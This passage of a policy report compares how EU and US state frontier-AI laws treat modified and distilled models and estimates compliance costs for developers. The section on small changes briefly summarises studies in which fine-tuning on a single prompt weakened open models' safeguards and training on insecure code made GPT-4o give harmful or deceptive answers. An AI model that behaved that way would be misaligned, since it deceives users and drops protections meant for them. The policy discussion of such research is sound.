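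Many customers write instructions for the model or connect it to a company database without training it or changing its parameters. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under its own name. The company decided that it was not a model provider, but it keeps technical documentation as a precaution. Hacker and Holweg would treat a company as a provider if its branding suggested that it had a stake in developing the model. They think a neutral name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid the problem.

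Sometimes it isn't clear who made the modification. A customer may supply the data and pay for the training while the original developer runs it and keeps the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding which of them is the modifier.

### Whose operations does California count?

SB 53, as archived by AGORA, has no one-third rule. Its two tests are whether a foundation model took more than 10^26 operations to train and whether a person has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train it. Neither modifier in the table is a frontier developer on any reading, because even the original training and the larger modification together total only 4.2 × 10^25 operations.

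SB 53 counts the original training together with later changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, but it doesn't specify whether the same developer must have done both. Suppose company A uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and company B adds 2 × 10^25. If A's operations count toward B's total, that total is 1.1 × 10^26 and B is a frontier developer. If only B's own operations count, neither company is covered, even though the model took more than 10^26 operations to produce.

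Legal summaries do not settle who is responsible when another company modifies a model. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, but does not address what happens when different companies do the work. Its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) instead emphasizes how much compute the person intends to use. This emphasis seems closer to the law's definition of a frontier developer. California's Department of Technology could recommend clarifying the point in its yearly review of the definitions.

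If only a company's own compute counts, a company could download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, remove its safeguards and release it without any obligations under SB 53. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so the same problem arises there.

SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, had explicit rules for modified models. An analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee describes an early version in which a new state body would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models from 2027. The version that reached the governor set the initial threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in compute costs. Below that threshold, the original developer's duties would have extended to the modified copy. This would have left fewer gaps than SB 53, but made developers responsible for changes they might not control.

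### Models that learn from other models

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, creates a new model without changing the original. The new model can gain much of the original's ability with less training compute, so it may be more capable than its training compute suggests.

New York's original RAISE Act counted a distilled model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. But the Act's main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so the clause would have covered a large lab's cheaper models, and perhaps a wealthy rival's, but not a start-up's single distilled model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments removed the clause.

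In the EU, a developer must count the compute it uses to generate private training data, including answers it later discards, but not the compute used to train the model that generated the data (the "teacher"). A distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute for generating those answers, therefore stays below the systemic-risk threshold even if its teacher took 2 × 10^26. Hacker and Holweg think a distilled model that effectively inherits its teacher's capabilities should also inherit its classification, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only if it is aware of the model.

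### What the original developer owes its customers

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two sets of documents that a provider must keep up to date. One is for the AI Office, on request. The other is for companies that want to build on the model, and the provider must offer it without waiting to be asked. It covers:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses;
- its architecture, parameters, and kinds of input and output;
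- the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both sets unless the model poses systemic risk. The US state laws give customers no comparable right, so customers must rely on the public transparency report.

The FAQ lists computational resources among the information for the AI Office, but not among the information for customers. A modifier may therefore receive a thorough description of a model without the compute figure it needs to apply the one-third rule. Developers could share this figure with modifiers in confidence, and the Commission could encourage this. The figure would reveal something about a developer's spending, but far less than a full account of its training methods would.

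Getting the documents can also be difficult. Endal and colleagues report that the IT company with the GPT-4 chatbots struggled to get the required documentation from OpenAI. The company decided it did not need the documents for its own compliance, but a company building a medical or hiring tool, which has stricter duties under other parts of the AI Act, might need them.

The original provider also needs information from the modifier. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider usually remains responsible when a modification stays below the threshold, but the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider what it changed. Orrick therefore recommends contracts in which the modifier agrees to report its changes, supply documentation and allow audits. The provider can also restrict certain kinds of fine-tuning, charge for updating its own documents and require the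 modifier to cover any fine caused by the modifier's breach.

Such contracts can give small modifiers the burdens that the Commission meant to spare them. A large provider can insist on these terms, and a start-up that depends on its model may have little choice but to accept them. The terms may also give the provider little protection, because a company with €1 million in the bank could reimburse little of a €15 million fine.

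Contracts are least effective for models that anyone can download. A provider that demands reports or payments from users may lose the open-source exemption, because the license must let people use and modify the model freely. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, but someone who intends to misuse a model can ignore its license.

### How much can a small change do?

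A modification can greatly improve a model's performance with very little compute. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's score on a mathematics competition roughly doubled. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the training used about 10^19 FLOP, or around three millionths of the compute used to train the original model. The EU's threshold for modifications would have been more than 100,000 times higher.

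Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on a single prompt weakened the safeguards of 15 open models against many kinds of harmful request.

A company that modifies a model can also make it harmful by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. An ordinary company is unlikely to use such data on purpose, but it might not check its data carefully or think to test a coding assistant on other subjects.

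None of these studies shows that a small modification can turn a weak model into a dangerous one. Removing a model's refusals mainly exposes what it already knows, and the 1,000 worked solutions probably helped the mathematics model use knowledge it already had. The danger depends heavily on the original model, so there is good reason to give its developer most of the responsibility. The Code already makes developers weigh this danger before they publish a model's weights. If customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, the developer can screen their data and test the results.

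### Should small modifiers have duties at all?

Most modifications are harmless. A retailer that trains a model on its customer-service transcripts has no more reason to test whether the model can help someone make nerve agents than a retailer that uses the model unchanged. If thousands of such companies needed outside evaluations lasting 20 business days, they would overwhelm the few qualified evaluators and learn very little. Hacker and Holweg argue more generally that safeguards cost least when the original developer puts them in place, because one company can then act instead of a thousand downstream.

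Paperwork would also do little to stop the most dangerous modifiers. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to plan an attack will not notify the Commission first. The duties would mainly affect companies that want to obey the law, most of which don't want to remove the safeguards.

Some businesses openly release less restricted versions of powerful models, and a regulator could reach them because they have names and customers. Hacker and Holweg propose combining the compute threshold with a review of whether a modification creates new risks or makes existing ones worse. This would cover such businesses, but a broad version would require every retailer that modifies a model to assess the change just to show that it was exempt.

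The Commission could cover this group with a narrower rule. Its guidelines already use a significant change in systemic risk as the test and treat compute only as an indicator. But its *General FAQ* says companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, which suggests that compute is the only test. The Commission could correct the FAQ and state that any company that deliberately removes a systemic-risk model's safeguards and then puts the modified model on the EU market becomes its provider, however little compute it used.

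## What does compliance cost?

Whichever company in the chain owes these duties must also pay for them. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a company releases one model a year or five, but each new model may need its own tests. Most published cost figures are estimates, often made by people who wanted the laws to be stricter or weaker.

| Kind of cost | Example | What makes it grow |
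|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Writing a safety framework | More governments with different rules |
| Testing | Hiring outside evaluators before a release | More models, and more risks to test for |
| Security | Paying staff to answer alerts at night | Stronger attackers to keep out |
| Audits and fees | Illinois's yearly audit | Few auditors, and few companies to share the fees |
| Delay | Postponing a release to finish tests | A more valuable release |
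| Legal uncertainty | Asking lawyers whether an event is reportable | Vaguer laws |

### New spending or old?

A law costs a company only the extra money it spends because of the law. If a lab already spends $10 million a year testing its models for dangerous capabilities, a law that requires the same tests adds nothing to this year's costs, but the lab can no longer cut that budget next year.

Supporters of California's SB 53 argued that most of its cost was of this kind. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, according to an Assembly floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the requirements "minimal" compared with companies' voluntary efforts (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). Both had an interest in the outcome.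 Anthropic already published a safety policy and system cards, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a rival that did neither.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, whose members would have to comply, thought the burden was greater. They considered the quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary and a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error. In the arguments reproduced by the legislature's analysts, neither side estimated what a developer would spend.

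For the leading labs, the supporters are probably right about the state laws. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins expect programs built for California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The firm advises companies on compliance, so it has little reason to play down the work.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter of the EU's Code goes "far beyond current industry practices", which means much of the cost of complying is new spending.

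Last year's budget is also an imperfect baseline. Anthropic warned California's legislators that competition could push labs to scale back their voluntary safety work. If Anthropic is right, the laws will cost companies more, and achieve more, than a comparison with past spending suggests, because they will prevent future cuts.

### An early estimate from 2023

The most detailed public estimate is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the nonprofit The Future Society published near the end of negotiations on the Act. It estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's version of the rules for general-purpose models, because that was the strictest version under negotiation. The Future Society combined public data with interviews at AI companies and testing organizations, and called the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

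| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality system | Total | Investment in the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

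For the smallest model, The Future Society reached its total as follows:

1. **Internal tests.** Five extra staff work for three months. Three are operations and legal officers earning €200,000 a year, and two are research scientists earning about €425,000. Together they cost about €363,000.
2. **Outside tests.** Experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day, which comes to about €28,000. The developer's own staff spend about €34,000 worth of time helping them, and the evaluator charges €30,000 for overhead. One model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation, so the average cost is 1.1 times €92,000, or about €101,000.
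3. **Documents and a quality management system** (the company's procedures for making sure it follows the rules). These cost a flat €360,000 for a model of any size.

Larger models need longer tests. The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would make internal testing last a third longer. It also assumed that at 10^26 FLOP an outside evaluation would take three months instead of one, and that nine in ten models would need a second evaluation.

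Compliance costs 1.7 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, while investment is 33 times as large. Compliance therefore falls steeply as a share of investment, largely because of the assumptions that document costs stay fixed, testing costs grow slowly, and chip costs rise in proportion to compute. If testing a frontier model were ten times as expensive as testing a small one, the share would fall much less.

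Some of the assumptions push the estimate up. The salaries are San Francisco rates, which The Future Society reckons are two to three times higher than those in the EU. The five staff are also on top of the testing teams the companies already had.

### How far can the estimate be trusted?

The percentages depend heavily on how The Future Society defined investment. It counted the full price of the chips and other hardware, plus a year of labor and energy, as the cost of a single model. It argued that raising this capital is the real obstacle for developers, and that cloud companies often cannot rent out enough chips at once. But a developer can use the same chips to train its next model or to serve customers, so counting their full price toward one model makes compliance look like a smaller share of investment than it is.

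*SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum explainer on an earlier draft of the California bill, cites experts who put the cost of a training run at the state threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. The Future Society's €1.41 million would be almost 2% of the cost of an $80 million run, which is still a small share but more than 25 times the earlier 0.07%. The $80 million figure has the opposite flaw, since it leaves out most of the research staff and the failed experiments that precede a successful run.

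The estimate was also for a law that the EU never adopted. Article 28b required outside experts, extensive testing and a quality management system, but in far less detail than the Code that companies now follow. If one outside expert spent the Code's suggested 20 business days on each of its four named risks, the work would take 80 days, and the fees alone would be $240,000 per model at The Future Society's rate. The Future Society had allowed for an average of 15 expert-days at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one would avoid this expense.

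The compliance estimates leave out security. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. At the €200,000 salary that The Future Society used for operations staff, they would cost €1 million a year, more than its entire compliance estimate for the smallest model. Companies with valuable models would pay for some of this protection without any law, so the cost added by regulation is smaller, but nobody in this debate has published a good estimate of it.

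The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used its results to argue that they would not hinder innovation, so its choices are worth checking. The investment figures it chose favor its case the most. Its central claim would still hold if compliance with the adopted law cost five times as much as it estimated. The cost for a 10^26 FLOP model would then be about €7 million, a modest sum for a company that can afford to train one.

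### Figures about a different part of the AI Act

Many articles quote much smaller or much more alarming numbers for the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the Act, repeats two of the best-known figures and applies them to "AI systems and models" in general. They are a cost of up to €400,000 and an overhead of up to 17% on development. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that.

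All of these figures concern high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as screening job applicants. The maker of a hiring tool has to document one product for one purpose. It does not have to protect the tool from professional spies or test whether the tool can help someone build a weapon.

The percentage is especially misleading for large models. A 17% overhead on The Future Society's investment figure for a 10^26 FLOP model would be €339 million, about 240 times The Future Society's own estimate of the compliance cost. Readers could instead underestimate the burden if they take the euro figures to mean that a systemic-risk model needs no more work than a hiring tool.

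The Future Society's estimate of €360,000 for documents and a quality system comes mostly from the Commission's 2021 assessment of high-risk systems. It argued that general-purpose models are more complex but that Article 28b was less demanding, so the two differences would roughly cancel out. That was a guess, and the figure based on it makes up 44% of the estimated total for the smallest model. The Code offers no better estimate, stating only that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources."

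### How many hours of paperwork?

American estimates usually count hours instead of euros. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI chatbots to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Rinehart opposed the bill and wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation.

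The draft included yearly audits and a ban on unreasonably risky models. New York later dropped both, so complying with the final law should take less time. The chatbot's estimates are also weak evidence because no company has yet had to comply with the law, so there are no records to base them on. Rinehart took the wide range of answers as a sign of how uncertain the costs were.

Even so, the estimated costs are fairly modest. The first year of paperwork would cost between $108,000 and $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers that California's economists used to estimate the cost of a set of privacy rules. The Future Society, which had the opposite political aim, estimated that documents and a quality system would cost €360,000. Paperwork therefore seems to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or euros, although neither estimate comes from observing a company do the work.

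In 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated the burden of a different rule, which would have required developers of advanced models to report to it every three months. It expected the main survey to cover between zero and 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides that total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule covered only five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each.

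The US Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told the department that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested that a company might pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Her lower figure is about 17 times the official estimate of 333 hours per company, which would cost about $34,000 at the same lawyer's wage. The trade groups represent companies that would have had to report, and Pundi X is not a frontier AI developer.

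Official estimates are not very reliable either. Rinehart cites a review of 200 government paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It found that one agency had understated a cost by as much as $270 million and another had overstated the time by more than 12 million hours. Chatbots generally gave higher estimates than officials did for the rules Rinehart tested, and he argues from this that officials systematically underestimate costs. For the Commerce Department's rule, though, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, which is below the official figure.

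### Fees and audits

Some states charge companies fees. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the full cost of administering the law among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but does not set an amount or specify whether a share depends on a company's revenue, its number of models or something else. Illinois also charges pro rata fees. California charges no such fee, so its taxpayers cover the cost of administering its law.

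California's budget figures give a rough idea of what the fees might be. The state's Department of Justice estimated that an earlier draft of SB 53 would cost it $2 million a year, mainly for eight staff. If New York and Illinois each spent that much and split it equally among six companies, each company would pay about $333,000 per state. The total of $667,000 a year would be more than most of the paperwork estimates. If only three companies registered, the fee would double.

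A company that does not register on time in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day and still owes its share.

Illinois's yearly audit has no market price yet. METR's review of Anthropic in the fall took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly 135 working days. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, a review of that size would cost about $400,000, plus the time of the developer's own staff. An audit that mostly checks records might take fewer days, but Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, which could raise their rates. A developer may save money by hiring a firm that already audits its cybersecurity, provided the firm can bring in the necessary AI experts.

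### Delay and doubt

Delaying a release for testing can cost a frontier developer more than the tests themselves. If a new model would earn $1 million a day more in profit than the one it replaces, a week's delay would cost $7 million, several times The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a 10^26 FLOP model. The loss would be smaller if customers bought a week later instead, and zero if the tests finished while engineers were still preparing the release.

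The state laws do not require a developer to wait for official approval, so any delay comes from the developer's own framework. In the EU, the Code's grace period for the full model report can let a signatory release a model before finishing the report.

The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that the trade group TechNet objected to Illinois requiring "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards. A cautious company may hire more lawyers or test more than the law requires. TechNet represents companies that wanted a weaker bill, but its objection has merit because auditors have no agreed standards for this work.

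California's trade groups wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. That would have spared companies penalties for honest mistakes they corrected in time, but it would also have let a company ignore a duty until the state noticed. Legislators had already cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In the EU, companies can gain some certainty by signing the Code. CSET expects signatories to face less administrative work than companies that prove compliance in another way, as Meta must.

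### One document for several governments

The laws overlap because developers sell the same models everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each state's law covers any developer whose models people in that state can use. The duties in New York's law apply in addition to those under other laws, so filing a report in California does not excuse a company from filing one in New York.

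| Task | Can one version serve the three states? | Can it also serve the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, if it is detailed enough for New York | Only as the public summary |
| Report on a new model | Yes, with machine-readable summaries for Illinois | No, the AI Office needs a longer, confidential report |
| Summary of internal risks | Mostly, but each state needs its own copy | No equivalent filing, though the model report can reuse the evidence |
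| Incident report | Yes, if it meets the 72-hour deadline | As a first draft; the EU also requires causes and follow-up |
| Registration | No, New York and Illinois have separate filings and fees | No, the EU requires a notice for each model |
| Compliance audit | Only Illinois requires one | No, though the AI Office might find the report useful |

Developers can save the most on the safety framework, because all three states list the same ten subjects and one published document can meet the most demanding version. That version is probably New York's. Its statute requires developers to describe each subject "in detail", a phrase that is not in the Illinois law. This is better support for METR's view that New York expects fuller frameworks than California does. If New York's regulator uses its rulemaking power, a framework that satisfies all three states today may need a supplement.

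Confidentiality makes a single document for the states and the EU less attractive, and so does the risk of fines. The states can fine a large developer for breaking any promise in its published framework. If the developer copies its EU commitments on manipulation into that framework, California may be able to enforce them, even though its law does not cover manipulation. Keeping two documents avoids this, but staff then have to update both and make sure they do not contradict each other.

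A developer can reuse much of the work that goes into its model report. One system card can serve all three states, although Illinois legislators added a requirement that large developers' summaries be machine-readable, meaning easy for software to process. Meeting that requirement should cost very little once a company has built a template. The EU report needs far more writing, but it draws on the same test results, so the company does not have to pay for the tests twice.

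Incident report forms are short, but a developer may have to file several for the same incident. If a frontier model caused a death, its developer could have to report it to California's emergency office, New York's DIGIT, two Illinois authorities and the EU's AI Office. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials compare what they know, but it would save developers work only if the other states agreed to treat a report filed in New York as filed with them too.

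### When a federal standard can take the place of a state one

All three states have clauses that could reduce the duplication if the federal government adopts suitable rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the procedure. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirements. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. After that, meeting the standard satisfies the corresponding state duty, and breaching it violates state law.

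In California and New York, the clauses cover only incident reports. DLA Piper (2025) describes the California version as available "in certain circumstances". New York also requires the developer to send it a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original to Washington. The clauses therefore save little work. A developer might avoid filling in a different form, but it must still write its framework, publish its transparency reports and summarize its internal risks for each state.

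Illinois offers much more relief than California and New York, but on stricter conditions. A designated federal standard can replace its framework and audit duties as well as its incident reports. To qualify, the standard must require equivalent audits and incident reports and address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. A federal rule that covers only incident reporting could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

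Federal guidance can qualify as a standard through which a large developer complies with state law, even if the guidance isn't binding. Opting in carries a risk, however, because a state could then seek to fine the developer for ignoring guidance that may carry no penalty of its own. The developer can later withdraw its declaration and return to the state's own rules.

None of the three clauses lets a company comply by following EU rules instead. A company can give the AI Office hundreds of pages on a model and still owe California a public summary of a few paragraphs. The summary will add little cost, because the company will already have done the expensive work.

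## Do the obligations weigh more heavily on smaller developers?

If a law gives every company the same duties, small companies usually spend a larger share of their money and staff on them. The US state laws mostly avoid this by exempting frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the most expensive duties. The EU offers much less relief, so a small developer of a systemic-risk model has nearly all the same duties as Google. How much this matters depends on how many small companies train such models.

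### Who is both small and covered?

Few covered developers are small in every sense, because a single training run at the states' threshold costs tens of millions of dollars. A company that can pay for one may have few employees or little revenue, but it must have wealthy investors or a wealthy parent company.

A company can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025, with a few dozen employees at most and no product on sale. It does not publish its training compute. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before it had much revenue, it would count as a smaller developer under the state laws despite its funding.

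The French company Mistral is a mid-sized developer. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and Epoch AI has estimated that its 2024 model, Large 2, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of the US states' threshold, so the EU's rules matter most for companies like it.

Some influential Chinese models with public weights have stayed below both thresholds. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Newer Chinese models may well have crossed the EU threshold. Alibaba, which also publishes model weights, would not qualify for the states' relief at any level of compute, because its group's revenue is far above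 $500 million.

The states' category of smaller frontier developers may have been empty until recently. The three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 came from OpenAI and xAI, and neither company is small. But nobody outside the companies can be sure, because smaller frontier developers do not register with any of the three states, and private companies seldom publish their revenue or compute. California's legislators anticipated this problem and directed the Department of Technology, in SB 53 (as archived by AGORA), to prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

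### What relief do small developers get?

The table compares the duties of a smaller frontier developer in the three states with those of a small or mid-sized company that has signed the EU's Code.

| Duty | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Full duty |
| Report on a new model | Seven basic facts | Same subjects, with less detail where size requires it |
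| Outside evaluation | None | Full duty, with the usual exceptions; the AI Office may help |
| Security of model weights | None | Full duty |
| Incident reports | Full duty | Full duty |
| Internal oversight | None | Simpler structure |

New York's relief became more generous for well-funded start-ups in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that the state's amendments brought the RAISE Act "neatly into alignment" with California's law, after the two had differed on definitions, duties and penalties. The earlier version set a threshold of $100 million in compute spending, so a start-up that had raised $3 billion and spent $200 million of it on compute for frontier models would have had to meet the full set of duties. Under the final law, it has to meet only the short list of duties as long as its revenue is $500 million or less.

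The Code mainly eases paperwork and management requirements for small companies. Samwald and colleagues expect a large signatory to make a board committee or another independent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk. A small one can give the job to a single board member. A large signatory must also put an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. Small companies need an executive to do this work too, but the Code's wording for them does not bar that executive from running research or product development. A small company's board can review risk management itself, whereas a large company needs an internal audit function or an equivalent.

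These concessions are sensible for a company with 40 employees, which may have only three or four executives. But the separation of roles exists because someone who wants to launch a product may be too willing to call it safe, and that temptation may be greater in a start-up that depends on one launch.

The Code also encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and lets them use forecasts produced with other developers when they estimate how soon their models will reach the next level of risk. Small developers would probably benefit most from this because they have fewer tests of their own, but they need a competitor willing to cooperate.

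### Does the 2026 Omnibus help?

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extends some of the Act's help for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to slightly larger companies called small mid-caps. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that growing companies face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs and should not suddenly have to meet the rules for large companies.

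According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A start-up with €2 billion in the bank and no sales could therefore qualify, although it is far richer than most companies the EU had in mind. Mistral's funding almost certainly put it over the balance-sheet limit, so its status would depend on its staff and turnover.

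Orrick lists four kinds of help that the Omnibus extends to small mid-caps:

- simplified templates for technical documentation;
- more proportionate expectations for quality management;
- priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under official supervision;
- lower caps on fines.

None of these measures seems to reduce the duties that Article 55 imposes on providers of systemic-risk models. The simpler documents and quality management apply to high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The sandboxes are for AI systems rather than the models they are built on. The lower caps on fines do not apply to those the Commission imposes on model providers.

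The Omnibus also postponed many duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but the AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. A start-up with a systemic-risk model therefore gets most of its relief from the Code, which had offered concessions to small mid-caps a year before the Omnibus.

### The argument that rules favor big companies

Venture capitalists have made the best-known version of this argument. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in start-ups. The paper argues that safety protocols, tests, disclosures and audits may be manageable for a company with hundreds of lawyers but are "onerous" for what it calls Little Tech companies, which often have no general counsel or head of policy. These companies already struggle to afford chips, data and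 skilled researchers, so compliance makes it even harder for them to compete.

Perault and Ramaswamy add that small developers have few ways to escape the costs. A pork farmer facing a California animal welfare law can raise some pigs to California's standard, stop selling there or charge customers more. A start-up can't easily keep its model out of one state or raise its prices. If it publishes the model's weights, it can forbid people in New York to use them but has no practical way to enforce the ban.

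They also worry that assessing catastrophic risks will distract small developers from ordinary safety problems that affect more people. For example, a start-up with two safety researchers might have them write about nerve agents when fixing its model's bad medical advice would help users more.

*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025) made a similar case to a House subcommittee. Thierer works at the free-market R Street Institute and wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models. He said that Little Tech struggles with "confusing and costly compliance requirements", but his source was another a16z article. Both pieces also quote the writer Jennifer Pahlka's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". They are therefore closer to one argument than to two independent pieces of evidence.

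Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by a law firm that advises AI companies, says the rules for general-purpose models nearly stopped the whole Act from passing because of fears that they would harm European developers such as Mistral. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to pause key parts of the Act for two years. Mistral had an obvious interest in a delay, but so did much larger signatories such as Airbus.

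### Are the covered companies really Little Tech?

The a16z argument is much stronger against broad AI laws than against laws with a high compute threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and New York amended the RAISE Act. They discussed RAISE alongside a California bill and a Colorado law about discrimination by AI systems, both of which reached far more companies. Their claim that state proposals would force "every open source AI model developer" to comply was wrong about RAISE even then, because RAISE had a spending threshold.

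The final state laws remove most of the remaining concern about smaller developers. A frontier developer without a general counsel probably has revenue below $500 million, so it does not have to write a framework, assess catastrophic risks or hire an auditor. It would still have to fill in seven basic facts about a model, which would take an employee a few hours at most.

The term Little Tech also covers very different companies. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Mistral, both of which can afford lawyers. A company that has raised billions could afford even several million dollars of compliance work.

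The argument is stronger in the EU, where money is only part of the burden. The five extra testing staff in The Future Society's estimate would equal 12.5% of the workforce at a company of 40, but only about 0.1% at a company of 4,000. A rich start-up can afford to hire them, but it still has to find them, and its few senior researchers must explain the model to them and check their work.

Time may be just as scarce for smaller developers. A signatory of the Code must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. A lab that already has a framework only needs to update it. A first-time developer must write one, including tiers for every named risk and reasons why those tiers keep the risk acceptable. Unless it started earlier, it has about six weeks to do this, counting the two weeks allowed for the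 notice.

Security also takes up a larger share of a small company's staff. The Code requires every signatory, whatever its size, to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

Large labs can also spread their compliance work over more models. The Code lets a signatory write one report for several closely connected models, which doesn't help a start-up with only one. Its exception for similarly safe models favors large labs too. The EU's duties therefore weigh more heavily on a small developer of systemic-risk models than on a large one, even if the small developer can afford them.

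### What evidence is there?

Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of the EU's privacy law that found that small companies' profits fell by 12%, compared with less than 5% for large companies. The study supports the idea that fixed duties hurt small companies more. But the privacy law applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, including shops with three employees, so the study is weak evidence about a law where even the smallest developers covered can afford a training run costing tens of millions of dollars. Many AI start-ups also make no profit, so a heavy burden would show up first in their hiring or in delayed releases.

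While experts were still drafting the EU's Code, ACT (2024), a trade group for app developers, asked for relief designed for small companies and for ready-made templates. In another submission before the final text, ACT warned that the Code risked "losing the trust and participation of smaller innovators". Apple has been a major funder of ACT, so the group does not speak only for small companies.

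That warning did not come true on a large scale. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but also Mistral and much smaller European developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA. The final Code's transparency chapter also includes a standard form for documenting a model, which is part of what ACT wanted.

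However, the list is weak evidence that small companies can bear the heaviest duties. The Commission notes that the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a "small number" of providers with the most advanced models, so a small developer without such a model can sign the whole Code and never have to carry out that chapter. Mistral's signature is stronger evidence because the company has probably trained a systemic-risk model, but it may have signed because proving compliance another way would have been more work.

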